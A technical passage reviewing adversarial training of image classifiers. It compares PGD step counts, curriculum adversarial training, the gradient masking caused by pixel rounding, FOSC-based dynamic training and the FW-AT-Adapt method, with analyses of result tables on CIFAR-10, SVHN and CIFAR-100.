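The toy example shows why this can help a short attack. Suppose each step is proportional to the gradient, scaled so that the pixel with the larger gradient moves by 4 levels. The first step goes to (4, 1.3) instead of (4, 4), because the second pixel has the smaller gradient. The second step ends at (8, −1.2), where the loss is 28.6, compared with 24 for PGD-2 with signs. The difference is larger for a single step of 8 levels, where the loss is 13.9 with the scaled gradient and −6.4 with signs.

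On real images, gradients vary widely between pixels, and a step proportional to the gradient may leave most pixels far inside the ball. Ten steps can make up for this, but two steps need a step size large enough that clipping brings many pixels to the edge, which partly restores the effect of the sign function. The PGD-2 runs in which Qin and colleagues saw collapse also replaced the plain sign step, using the Adam optimiser, which rescales the gradient by its recent history. Andriushchenko and Flammarion list this among the likely reasons why their own PGD-2 training did better, so dropping the sign function does not by itself make two steps safe.

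## Does it help to begin with weak attacks and strengthen them?

PGD-2 and PGD-10 training keep the number of attack steps fixed throughout training. *Curriculum learning* instead trains a model on easy examples first and harder ones later, which can speed up ordinary training and improve accuracy on new data. In adversarial training, the number of attack steps seems a convenient way to set the difficulty, and the shorter attacks used early on also take less compute.

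Cai and colleagues built curriculum adversarial training on this idea. They reported that it raised worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 45% to 66% with a ResNet-50. But the gain depends on rounding the pixel values at test time, which can make a model look robust when it isn't. In later tests, apparently without rounding, the curriculum's robust accuracy was about the same as that of standard adversarial training or slightly lower.

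### Lessons, mixed batches and rounding

The curriculum has lessons numbered from 0 to K. In lesson l, the model trains on images attacked with PGD(l), which starts from the clean image and takes l steps of size ε/l, where ε is the attack radius. Lesson 0 therefore uses clean images, and lesson 1 is FGSM training. K is 7 on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, and 10 on SVHN, with ε = 12/255.

The model's own progress decides when a lesson ends:

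1. Train for one epoch with PGD(l).
2. Attack each validation image separately with PGD(1), PGD(2) and so on up to PGD(l). The validation score is the share of images that the model classifies correctly every time, including without an attack.
3. If the score has not improved for 10 epochs, restore the weights from the best epoch and start lesson l + 1. Otherwise, repeat the lesson for another epoch.

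The score includes the weaker attacks because a model can lose its resistance to them. In an SVHN run with a ResNet-50, accuracy against PGD(6) and PGD(7) reached almost 100% after lesson 7, but accuracy against PGD(6) had dropped below 10% by lesson 9. Cai and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting and counter it with *batch mixing*. In lesson l, they divide each batch into l + 1 equal parts and attack each part with a different number of steps, from 0 to l, so the model keeps training on the earlier attacks.

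They also added *quantisation*, which rounds every pixel of a test image to one of 16 values (4 bits) before the network classifies it. They did this because models that resisted all attacks of up to K steps often failed against longer ones.

Cai and colleagues write that the basic curriculum shortens training significantly, but they give no timings. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ignition Phase*, object that waiting for the score to stop improving uses a lot of extra compute. Each lesson ends with ten epochs that the algorithm discards, or about 80 over the eight lessons on CIFAR-10. By the K+1 rule, and without batch mixing, these take as many passes as 45 epochs of PGD-7 training. After every epoch of lesson 7, validation takes a further 1 + 2 + … + 7 = 28 attack steps per validation image, because the attacks have different step sizes and cannot share steps. With a validation set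 a tenth the size of the training set, this would add about a third to the compute of each epoch in that lesson.

### The gain disappears without rounding

Cai and colleagues tested each component separately. Their worst-case accuracy covers PGD with 1 to 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps, an iterative attack by Carlini and Wagner, and black-box attacks, which use adversarial examples made on a different model. These are the results for ResNet-50:

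| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, rounded | SVHN | SVHN, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 45.39% | 46.27% | 19.59% | 19.59% |
| Batch mixing only | 38.69% | 39.90% | 32.65% | 72.67% |
| Curriculum only | 41.09% | 62.78% | 0.00% | 62.39% |
| Curriculum and batch mixing | 2.85% | 65.93% | 0.43% | 75.66% |

Without rounding, the curriculum did not raise worst-case accuracy on either dataset. On CIFAR-10 it was 4.3 points lower than with standard training, and adding batch mixing left almost no robustness. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10 with a larger network, DenseNet-161. Worst-case accuracy was 46.18% with standard training, 41.40% with the curriculum alone, 1.20% with the curriculum and mixing, and 69.27% when rounding was added to both.

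The low figures look like catastrophic overfitting. The CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 trained with the curriculum and mixing had 73.36% accuracy against PGD(1) to PGD(7) alone, compared with 45.78% for standard training, but only 2.85% against the full set of attacks. The network had learned to resist little beyond the attacks used in training, even though those attacks had up to seven steps.

The curriculum's design makes such a collapse fairly likely. Lesson 1 is FGSM training from the clean image, the setting in which Wong and colleagues saw robust accuracy fall to zero on CIFAR-10. The validation score in that lesson covers only clean images and FGSM, so it cannot detect the collapse. Later lessons add only a little variety. At a radius of 8/255, PGD(7) can change a pixel by only about 1.1, 3.4, 5.7 or 8 levels in either direction, because it always takes seven equal steps from the same starting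 point. PGD(6) produces a different set of values, which may partly explain why a model can resist one attack and fail against the other.

Training with ten attack steps can also collapse. Cai and colleagues trained a DenseNet-161 on SVHN with the standard method, and it reached 88% accuracy under PGD(10), the attack used in training, but 9% under PGD(50) and 5% under PGD(100). The 40.38% they published for this method comes from a different checkpoint, which they chose for its worst-case accuracy on validation images. At the same radius, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 without collapse using ten steps of ε/5, twice the ε/10 used in PGD(10). The larger step size may explain the different outcome, but the networks and training schedules also differed.

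On clean images, the full method had 88.49% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 95.30% on SVHN with a ResNet-50, compared with 94.31% and 95.66% for ordinary training. Cai and colleagues attribute the small drop to the clean images and weak attacks in their curriculum. This explanation is plausible, but collapsed models also tend to have high clean accuracy, as the PGD-2 models did at large radii.

### How rounding can defeat an attack without removing adversarial examples

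With 4 bits, each of the 16 possible pixel values covers about 16 brightness levels. Changing a pixel within that range doesn't change its rounded value, which jumps only at the boundary. The derivative of the rounding is therefore zero almost everywhere, so an attack that computes its gradient through the rounding gets zero for every pixel and stays at its starting point.

An attacker can compute the gradient without the rounding, but this attacks a different model from the one under test. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 20, which falls in the rounding range from 16 to 31. If the gradient is positive, the attack raises the brightness to 28, and the rounding cancels the change. Lowering it to 12 would move it into the range below and change the network's input by 16 levels, twice the perturbation radius. PGD without the rounding does not account for these boundaries.

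Cai and colleagues explain the benefit differently. They argue that rounding leaves fewer possible adversarial examples, so a weak attack during training probably finds the same ones as a strong attack at test time. But roughly 2^3072 rounded images are within reach at a radius of 8/255, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values and each can reach about two rounded values. A seven-step attack visits hardly any of these images.

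Their SVHN results also fit this explanation poorly. If rounding only made strong attacks no better than weak ones, accuracy with rounding should not exceed accuracy under weak attacks without it. But the ResNet-50 trained with the curriculum alone had 10.72% accuracy against PGD(1) to PGD(10) without rounding, and 62.39% against the full set of attacks with rounding. So rounding seems to have disrupted the weak attacks too. It may also have removed some real adversarial examples, and these figures don't distinguish between the two effects.

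The black-box attacks are a partial safeguard because they need no gradient from the tested model. However, they are usually much weaker than direct attacks, so a model can pass a black-box test with little robustness. In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) found that a CIFAR-10 model with standard adversarial training had 40.02% accuracy under a direct PGD-20 attack and 65.60% when the same attack used a different network to make the examples.

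Cai and colleagues cite two papers showing that attackers can easily break quantisation on its own, but argue that it works in combination with their training. In *SAT*, Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner (2020) later found that the combined method suffers from gradient obfuscation, where a defence makes an attacker's gradients useless. They left the method out of their comparison, partly because its non-differentiable component complicates the evaluation, and gave no corrected accuracy. The true robustness of the full method is therefore unknown. The 2.85% measured without rounding doesn't establish it, because the rounded model computes a different function.

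A convincing test would need an *adaptive attack*, designed for the complete model including the rounding. The usual approach is to round the image in the forward pass but ignore the rounding in the backward pass, which gives a useful gradient. The attack should also choose between the rounded values that each pixel can reach, since smaller changes have no effect. Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, would be a good independent check. If it succeeds on many images where PGD fails, the model's gradients are masked.

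### Is an attack with more steps a stronger attack?

The curriculum requires each attack to be stronger than the one before. Cai and colleagues define an attack's strength by how close it comes to the highest loss in the ball. They assume that PGD(k) gets closer as k increases, but this may not hold when the step size is ε/k.

The toy image with two pixels from the comparison of FGSM and PGD-2 shows how. Its loss changes by 3a + b − 0.6ab, the radius is 8 levels, and the highest loss in the ball is 54.4. Starting from the clean image with steps of 8/k gives:

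| Steps k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final change in loss | −6.4 | 24.0 | 34.1 | 39.2 | 30.1 | 34.1 | 37.0 |

Lesson 4 is harder here than lessons 5, 6 and 7. With five steps, the attack first reaches (1.6, 1.6), where the gradient for the second pixel is only 0.04. The sign rule ignores the gradient's size, so it raises the pixel by another full step, just before the gradient turns negative. The attack must then use two of its remaining steps to bring the pixel back to zero. The result depends on where the steps fall relative to the turning point, so adding a step can easily weaken the attack.

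Increasing the number of steps never solves this problem completely, because the steps always add up to exactly the radius and leave no extra distance for a change of direction. In the toy example, the loss never exceeds 41.7, however large k is. A real image has thousands of pixels that change direction at different moments, which should smooth out much of the irregularity, but the steps would still leave no extra distance.

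The forgetting on SVHN is evidence that an attack with more steps can be weaker on real images too. In lesson 9, the model was most accurate against PGD(9), the attack it was training on, while PGD(6) fooled it on more than 90% of images. Attack strength depends on the model's current weights as well as on the algorithm, so no fixed list of step counts can guarantee that the attacks get stronger.

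Wang and colleagues criticise the same assumption because extra steps may overshoot and produce worse adversarial examples. They trained models with 10 to 40 steps of size ε/6 and found very similar robustness, so extra steps made little difference once the attack could reach the edge of the ball. They also measured how close each attack came to a local maximum of the loss. This varied widely within a single lesson, so a model trained with a fixed number of steps gets weak and strong examples at the same time.

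### Later tests of the curriculum

Wang and colleagues retested the curriculum on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with a small eight-layer network and a WideResNet. Their C&W attack uses PGD steps with Carlini and Wagner's loss, which compares the correct class's score with the highest score among the wrong classes. *Ignition Phase* adds a 2025 comparison that includes AutoAttack.

| Test | Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | Another attack |
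|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 8-layer network | Standard | 66.31% | 40.02% | 36.33% (C&W) |
| Wang and colleagues, 8-layer network | Curriculum | 72.40% | 40.12% | 35.77% (C&W) |
| Wang and colleagues, WideResNet | Standard | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% (C&W) |
| Wang and colleagues, WideResNet | Curriculum | 77.43% | 46.06% | 42.28% (C&W) |
| *Ignition Phase* | Standard | 71.03% | 41.01% | 35.70% (AutoAttack) |
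| *Ignition Phase* | Curriculum | 73.02% | 40.65% | 34.61% (AutoAttack) |

On the WideResNet, the curriculum's retention is 101% under PGD-20 but only 90% under C&W, and it loses ten points of clean accuracy. The standard figures match those Mądry and colleagues had published, so Wang and colleagues probably copied them rather than retraining the model. Small differences in implementation could then account for some of the gap. On the small network, where they trained both models themselves, the curriculum raised clean accuracy by six points and hardly changed robust accuracy.

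Wang and colleagues most likely did not use quantisation. They describe the baseline only as PGD training with a gradually increasing number of steps, and mention neither rounding nor batch mixing. They also state that all their defended models used a random start and steps of ε/4, although they took the baselines' other settings from the original papers. If this reading is right, they tested the step schedule with a better attack than the original one, and their results don't show how well the full method works. The results agree with the original ablation, in which the curriculum alone lost 4.3 points of worst-case accuracy. On the WideResNet it lost 4.5 points under C&W.

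The black-box results look better for the curriculum, but mostly because its clean accuracy is higher. On the small network, it had 71.13% accuracy under transferred PGD-20 attacks, compared with 65.60% for standard training. Wang and colleagues take such gains as a sign that weak early attacks improve final robustness, but each model was within about a point of its clean accuracy, so these attacks barely affected either one.

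*Ignition Phase* used 20-step attacks for standard training, and the curriculum kept 97% of standard training's accuracy under AutoAttack. The paper describes the curriculum's lessons, waiting period and return to the best weights, but again doesn't mention rounding. The loss of 1.1 points is small but probably not just noise, since standard training scored between 35.70% and 36.25% in three CIFAR-10 comparisons in the same paper. All these scores are low compared with the 44.33% that standard PGD training reaches in the FastAT Benchmark, so the ranking might change with a better-tuned recipe.

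The survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) concludes that curricula improve clean accuracy while preserving robustness. For the step-count curriculum, the results from the small network and the 2025 test roughly support this, but the WideResNet results contradict it. Recent work tends to define difficulty in other ways. *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (2026), for example, uses a curriculum to compress a training set into a small synthetic one. It ranks attacked images by their estimated margin, a measure of how close they are to being misclassified, and concentrates training on the images with the smallest margins.

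### The remaining case for an easy start

The curriculum was originally meant to reduce overfitting. Cai and colleagues observed that with standard training, worst-case accuracy on test images peaked at around 45% and then fell, while accuracy on attacked training images kept rising. A simpler remedy is to keep the weights from the epoch with the best robust validation accuracy. When Sitawarin and colleagues did this, standard training did about as well as TRADES and better than several curricula.

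Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* that models trained on hard examples generalise worse than models trained on easy ones, and that the gap grows with the perturbation radius. This gives some theoretical support for using easier examples, but it does not show that their order matters.

Shi and Liu (2024), in *A Closer Look at Curriculum Adversarial Training*, do address the order. They derive an upper bound on the final adversarial error after T updates, which has roughly this form:

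$$\text{error} \;\le\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} e_t \;+\; O\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} t\,\Delta_t\Big) \;+\; \text{complexity term}$$

Here e_t is the training error on the adversarial examples of update t, and Δ_t measures how far those examples have moved since the previous update. The complexity term depends on the type of network and the amount of data. Early in training, the weights change quickly and the adversarial examples move a lot. Small perturbations limit this movement, and they can grow once the weights change more slowly.

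The argument applies poorly to a curriculum of step counts. Shi and Liu treat the number of steps as another way to control the size of the perturbation. But PGD(1) already moves every pixel by the full radius, and later lessons move some pixels less, so the largest jump in size comes between lessons 0 and 1. Their proof also assumes that each attack finds the true maximum, which a deliberately weak attack does not. Their experiments use friendly adversarial training, a method from *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) that stops an attack near the decision boundary. The movement term was smaller for this method than for standard training.

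The best evidence for starting with weak attacks comes from cases where a network fails to learn under standard adversarial training. Sitawarin and colleagues trained a network this way on MNIST with a very large radius of 0.45, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. It gave the same output for every image and had 11.22% accuracy. Changing the optimiser, learning rate or random seed did not help at any radius of 0.35 or more. Training did succeed with three curricula that measured difficulty by something other than the number of attack steps. These networks reached about 98% accuracy on clean images and 54% to 66% under AutoAttack.

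The three curricula do not have this advantage at every large radius. Standard training still works on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, where it reached 23.78% robust accuracy, compared with 18.94 to 23.19% for the curricula.

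## Can a measurement taken during training set the number of steps?

The number of steps is a poor guide to an attack's strength, which is one reason the curriculum of Cai and colleagues worked less well than they hoped. Wang and colleagues instead measured how much each attack could still improve. Their method raised robust accuracy a little but saved no compute. Two later methods save compute by using a measurement. FW-AT-Adapt tracks how often the gradient changes sign during an attack, and DEAT tracks the gradient's size.

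On CIFAR-10, FW-AT-Adapt kept 99% of the robust accuracy of ten-step training in 34% of the training time. But PGD-2 kept 97% in 31% of the time without the measurement, so at the usual radius the measurement adds little to a well-tuned short attack.

### How far an attack is from a local maximum

Wang and colleagues call their measure the *first-order stationary condition* (FOSC). It estimates how much the loss could still rise if the attacker moved from the current point x_k to the best point in the ε-ball around the original image x_0. The estimate treats the loss as linear around x_k:

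$$c(x_k) = \max_{\|x-x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \langle x - x_k,\; g\rangle$$

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image at x_k, and the angle brackets mean multiplying pixel by pixel and adding up the results. To solve the maximisation, split x − x_k into (x − x_0) − (x_k − x_0). Only x − x_0 depends on the choice of x. Its product with g is largest when every pixel changes by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, which gives ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. Therefore

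$$c(x_k) = \varepsilon\|g\|_1 - \langle x_k - x_0,\; g\rangle = \sum_i |g_i|\,\big(\varepsilon - \operatorname{sign}(g_i)\,\delta_i\big)$$

where δ_i is the current change to pixel i. No term in the sum can be negative. A pixel contributes nothing if its gradient is zero or if it has already reached the edge of the ball on the side where the loss rises. FOSC is zero when one or the other holds for every pixel.

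Suppose an image has two pixels, ε = 1, and the gradient is (3, −1) at both points below. The absolute values of the gradient sum to 4. For the perturbation (1, 1), the product with the gradient is 3 − 1 = 2, so c = 4 − 2 = 2. All of c comes from the second pixel, which is at the wrong edge. For (1, −1), the product is 3 + 1 = 4, so c = 0.

FOSC can be zero even when the attack hasn't found the highest loss in the ball. In the toy image used earlier, with a loss of 3a + b − 0.6ab and a radius of 8, FOSC is zero at (8, −8), where the loss reaches its maximum of 54.4. It is also zero at (−8, 8), where the loss is only 22.4, because moving either pixel slightly from there lowers the loss. FOSC is zero at a saddle point inside the ball too, where the gradient is zero and the loss is 5.

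FOSC also depends on the size of the gradient. It cannot exceed 2ε‖g‖₁, so an image on which the loss is nearly flat gets a low value whatever point the attack has reached. A rule that compares every image with the same threshold may therefore stop an attack because the gradient is small and not because the attack is good.

In practice, FOSC tracked attack strength. Wang and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 test images with PGD-10 on an adversarially trained eight-layer network, and sorted the results into 20 groups by FOSC, from 0 to 0.1. Groups with lower FOSC had lower accuracy and higher loss, and both relationships were roughly linear. They also followed 20 random images through the attack step by step. FOSC fell towards zero on all of them, while the loss levelled off at very different values. A single threshold for all images therefore makes more sense for FOSC than for the loss.

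FOSC also helped to explain why some trained models were more robust than others. With 20 attack steps, step sizes of ε/2 and ε/4 produced the most robust models, and in the last epoch of those runs, the examples' FOSC values were concentrated closest to zero. The loss distributions were almost the same for all step sizes.

### Weak attacks in the first 20 epochs

Wang and colleagues then compared FOSC at epochs 10, 60 and 100 of a 120-epoch training run. The ten-step attack reached much lower values at epoch 10 than at the later epochs. They took this as a sign that the model overfits to strong attacks early on. A simpler possibility is that the loss surface of a barely trained network is smooth or flat, so any attack soon gets close to a local maximum. In that case, ten steps would be unnecessary at this stage but might not be harmful.

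To test their explanation, they replaced PGD with FGSM in the first 20 epochs and left the other 100 unchanged. This improved both the final robustness and the attacks in the later epochs, where the density of FOSC values between 0 and 0.1 rose from less than 30% to more than 35%. Both runs used the same PGD attack by then, so the difference must come from the models. The FGSM start seems to have led to a loss surface on which PGD gets closer to a local maximum.

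The experiment supports the view that strong attacks early in training can do harm, but it used one small network, and Wang and colleagues show the gain in robustness only as curves. Starting with FGSM also cuts the number of passes by 14%, by the K+1 rule. It has the usual risk of one-step training, although 100 epochs of PGD should give a model time to recover from an early collapse.

### A threshold that falls to zero

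*Dynamic adversarial training* turns this observation into a rule. In epoch t, the threshold for FOSC is

$$c_t = \max\Big(c_{\max} - t\,\frac{c_{\max}}{T'},\; 0\Big)$$

On CIFAR-10, c_max is 0.5, T′ is 100 and training lasts 120 epochs. The threshold therefore starts at 0.5, falls to 0.25 by epoch 50 and is zero for the last 20 epochs. Wang and colleagues suggest estimating c_max from the average FOSC of a batch of weak adversarial examples, such as those from FGSM.

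For each batch, training proceeds as follows:

1. Start PGD-10 from a random point in the ball, with steps of ε/4.
2. After each step, compute FOSC for every image.
3. Stop changing an image once its FOSC is at or below c_t, and continue with the others.
4. When every image has stopped or the attack has taken ten steps, update the weights on the resulting batch.

The published pseudocode is ambiguous on step 3. Read literally, its formula would keep attacking the images that have already met the threshold and stop attacking the others. The comment beside it describes the opposite, and the code that Wang and colleagues released, *pgd_attack.py*, matches the comment.

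The rule gives each image its own number of steps, but the released code saves no compute. It multiplies the step by zero for images that have stopped and still runs the whole batch through the network ten times. Measuring FOSC adds one gradient computation per batch, after the last step, because the earlier gradients are also used to take the next step. With ten steps, the released method therefore takes 12 passes per batch, slightly more than the usual 11. Dropping finished images from the batch would save compute, but Wang and colleagues report no training times.

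The code also departs from the formula when the attack starts from a random point, because it measures each pixel's change from that point instead of from the original image. The resulting errors have no preferred direction and should largely cancel over the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, so they probably do not affect the results much.

### Results of dynamic training

Wang and colleagues tested dynamic training alongside standard training and the curriculum, with the same networks and attacks.

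| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-layer network | Standard | 66.31% | 40.02% | 36.33% |
| 8-layer network | Step-count curriculum | 72.40% | 40.12% | 35.77% |
| 8-layer network | Dynamic | 72.17% | 42.40% | 37.26% |
| WideResNet | Standard | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| WideResNet | Dynamic | 85.03% | 48.70% | 47.27% |

On the WideResNet, dynamic training gains 2.9 points under PGD-20 (106% retention) but only 0.5 under C&W (101%). With 10,000 test images, the sampling error of each accuracy is about half a point, so the gain under C&W could be chance. The two attacks differ mainly in the loss they maximise, so the model may have become harder to attack specifically through cross-entropy, the loss used in training, without becoming much more robust. AutoAttack, which appeared a year later, would have been a better test.

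The small network gives a fairer comparison with the curriculum. Both methods have about 72% clean accuracy, and dynamic training is 2.3 points better under PGD-20 and 1.5 points better under C&W. This suggests that measuring the attack's progress is better than counting steps, but it is not conclusive because the two methods also increase the attack's strength at different times. The curriculum starts with clean images, and Wang and colleagues did not test a simple schedule of step counts with the same timing as their threshold.

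The advantage over standard training also depends on the radius. It shrank when models were trained and tested at smaller radii, and was smallest at 2/255. On MNIST with a radius of 0.3, robust accuracy under PGD-20 was 91.27%, compared with 90.62% for standard training.

### The convergence theorem and its assumption

Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem about the whole training process. In simplified notation, it reads

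$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla L_S(\theta^t)\|_2^2 \;\le\; 4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{L\Delta}{T}} \;+\; \frac{2L_{\theta x}^2\,\bar c}{\mu}$$

The left side is the average squared gradient of the worst-case training loss L_S over T weight updates. A small value means training has nearly reached a stationary point. On the right, σ² bounds the noise from using batches, Δ is the initial loss minus the lowest possible loss, and L bounds how quickly the gradient of the worst-case loss can change. The first term shrinks as training gets longer, but the second does not, and it grows with c̄, the highest FOSC remaining after the attacks. L_θx bounds how much the gradient for the weights can change when the image changes, and μ describes how sharply the loss peaks inside the ball.

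The proof makes three main assumptions. The gradients must change smoothly with the weights and the image, the noise must have limited variance, and the loss must be μ-strongly concave in the image throughout the ball. Strong concavity means that the loss curves downward in every direction by at least a fixed amount. It guarantees a single peak, and it lets FOSC bound the distance to that peak. If an attack stops with a FOSC of c̄, its example lies within √(c̄/μ) of the true maximum, so the gradient for the weights is off by at most L_θx√(c̄/μ). Squaring this error gives the term that remains after long training. (The published version thanks a reader for finding a bug in the original proof.)

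Strong concavity cannot hold for the networks in these experiments. They use ReLU activations, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. With the weights and normalisation fixed, such a network divides the space of images into regions, and within each region its class scores are exactly linear in the pixels. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) uses this property to compute the second derivatives of the loss in closed form. In the notation of *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020), they are

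$$H = W\big(\operatorname{diag}(p) - p\,p^{\top}\big)W^{\top}$$

where W contains the derivatives of the class scores with respect to the pixels and p contains the predicted probabilities. The sign of the curvature depends on the matrix in the middle. *Why Adversarial Training of ReLU Networks Is Difficult?* (2022) proves that none of its eigenvalues is negative, so within a region the cross-entropy loss curves upward or is flat, whatever the direction.

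This rules out the assumption. Every ball contains part of at least one linear region. For two different images in that region, the loss at one lies on or above the tangent at the other, whereas strong concavity with any μ > 0 requires it to lie strictly below.

*Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018) reaches the same result about curvature and adds that the matrix H has rank at most the number of classes. On CIFAR-10, the loss within a region can therefore curve in at most 10 of 3,072 independent directions. The paper also notes that the loss is not convex over the whole space. The slope can change abruptly at the boundaries between regions, which the second derivatives don't capture, and many such changes can bend the loss downward over longer distances. An attack step can therefore overshoot even though the loss never curves downward within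 a region.

Wang and colleagues defend the assumption by citing work on distributionally robust optimisation. That approach subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original image, and a large enough penalty makes a smooth loss concave. Their objective has no such penalty, only a hard limit on how much each pixel can change. They also suggest that the inner problem becomes more concave as the radius shrinks. The problem does get easier, but in a ReLU network a smaller ball crosses fewer boundaries between linear regions, so the loss inside it should become closer to linear or convex.

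Even if the assumption held, the theorem would not support using weak attacks early in training. Repeating the proof with a separate FOSC limit for each update replaces c̄ with the average limit, so every weak attack makes the guarantee worse. The theorem would show at most that dynamic training still converges, so the case for its schedule depends on the experiments.

### Setting the number of steps from the distortion

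Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, set out to save training time. Their method, FW-AT-Adapt, uses one number of steps for nearly all the batches of an epoch and adjusts it from one epoch to the next. It replaces PGD with the Frank-Wolfe attack, which updates the perturbation by

$$\delta_{k+1} = (1-\gamma_k)\,\delta_k + \gamma_k\,\varepsilon\operatorname{sign}(g_k)$$

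The term ε·sign(g_k) is the corner of the ball where the loss would be highest if it were linear. Each step moves the perturbation a fraction γ_k of the way towards that corner. γ_k is 1 for the first step, which is therefore the same as FGSM, and gets smaller afterwards. The perturbation is always a weighted average of corners, so it stays inside the ball without clipping.

A pixel whose gradient keeps the same sign throughout the attack ends at the edge of the ball. If the sign changes, the moves partly cancel and the pixel ends somewhere inside. The *distortion ratio* measures how much cancelling has taken place:

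$$\text{distortion} = \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\varepsilon\sqrt{d}}$$

Here d is the number of pixel values. The ratio is 1 when every pixel is at the edge. For an attack of two steps, it depends only on γ₁ and on the share s of pixels whose gradient changes sign:

$$\text{distortion} = \sqrt{1 - 4s\,\gamma_1(1-\gamma_1)}$$

With γ₁ = 2/3, for example, a pixel whose gradient changes sign ends at a third of the radius, on the opposite side from where the first step put it. If 20% of the pixels do this, the distortion is 0.91. PGD would not work for this measurement, because large enough steps push its pixels to the edge no matter how often the gradient changes sign.

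Tsiligkaridis and Roberts found that the ratio reveals catastrophic overfitting. They trained a network with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for 30 epochs. Robustness peaked around epoch 15 and collapsed around epoch 23, and the distortion fell at the same time. This drop was visible with the two-step attack, even though the attack fooled the model on only 16% of images. In collapsed models, more than 30% of the pixels changed sign between the two steps, compared with as few as 10% in more robust ones. This fits Andriushchenko and Flammarion's explanation, since frequent sign changes mean that the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to the gradient elsewhere in the ball. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts acknowledge that gradient alignment, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's measure, may be a slightly clearer signal.

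The rule for setting the number of steps K follows from this:

1. In the first few batches of each epoch, attack with two Frank-Wolfe steps and train on the results as usual.
2. Average the distortion over these batches.
3. If the average is above a target r, halve K for the rest of the epoch, but use at least one step.
4. Otherwise, add two steps to K, up to a maximum of 15.

A run that used six steps in the previous epoch therefore continues with three or eight. The measurement takes almost no compute, because the model trains on the two-step examples anyway and computing the distortion takes no further pass through the network.

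The rule also has some theoretical support. If the distortion of a K-step attack is at least √(1 − η), its perturbation differs from that of FGSM by at most √((K − 1)η) times ε√d, the greatest length a perturbation can have. When η is tiny, the extra steps therefore barely change the perturbation or the weight update. But the bound is loose at the targets used in practice. For ten steps and a distortion of 0.9, it allows a difference of 1.3 times the greatest length, which is larger than either perturbation. The rule also measures the distortion of only a two-step attack, while the theorem concerns that of the full attack. The theorem is a good reason to use fewer steps when distortion is high, but it doesn't guarantee that a model trained with the rule keeps its robustness.

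### Accuracy and training time of FW-AT-Adapt

In every run, Tsiligkaridis and Roberts took a network trained on clean images and trained it adversarially for 30 epochs. The radius in this table is 8/255, and both ratios are relative to PGD-10.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Minutes | Retention | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-10 | 82.31% | 45.38% | 49.8 | 100% | 100% |
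| CIFAR-10 | PGD-5 | 82.46% | 45.46% | 28.3 | 100% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-2 | 83.42% | 44.12% | 15.3 | 97% | 31% |
| CIFAR-10 | FW-AT-Adapt, r = 0.900 | 82.34% | 45.09% | 16.9 | 99% | 34% |
| CIFAR-10 | FW-AT-Adapt, r = 0.865 | 83.31% | 41.80% | 11.5 | 92% | 23% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM, random start | 78.38% | 35.97% | 11.1 | 79% | 22% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD-10 | 59.07% | 23.10% | 49.8 | 100% | 100% |
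| CIFAR-100 | PGD-2 | 60.65% | 21.99% | 15.3 | 95% | 31% |
| CIFAR-100 | FW-AT-Adapt, r = 0.899 | 60.60% | 21.64% | 15.1 | 94% | 30% |
| CIFAR-100 | FW-AT-Adapt, r = 0.830 | 61.12% | 19.97% | 11.9 | 86% | 24% |
| CIFAR-100 | FGSM, random start | 50.20% | 16.47% | 11.0 | 71% | 22% |

Training time with the fixed attacks is almost exactly 6.7 minutes plus 4.3 minutes per attack step. This implies that FW-AT-Adapt with r = 0.900 used an average of about 2.4 steps per batch on CIFAR-10. It gained one point over PGD-2 for 10% more time, but this is a small gain from a single comparison. On CIFAR-100, where it averaged about two steps, it was slightly less robust than PGD-2 at the same training time. FW-AT-Adapt therefore saves time mostly by using few steps, and choosing when to use them adds little at this radius.

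PGD-2's high retention is probably also due to its step size. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts used steps of 2.5ε/K, or 1.25ε each for two steps, which leaves the attack room to change direction.

Lower targets give a better result relative to one-step training. With r = 0.865, the attack averaged about 1.1 steps and took hardly longer than FGSM, but robust accuracy was 5.8 points higher. An occasional longer attack may be enough to prevent a collapse. However, the FGSM baseline is weak here. Teymourian and colleagues measured 42.48% for FGSM under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18, which is more than FW-AT-Adapt reaches with r = 0.865.

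At 16/255, where PGD-2 is less reliable, the adaptive rule seems to help more. Under a 50-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10, FW-AT-Adapt had 29.57% robust accuracy, compared with 24.76% for PGD-2 and 31.29% for PGD-10. FW-AT-Adapt therefore kept 95% of PGD-10's robust accuracy, while PGD-2 kept 79% and PGD-5 kept 98%. FW-AT-Adapt's clean accuracy was 58.46%, lower than the 61.72% to 63.21% of the PGD models.

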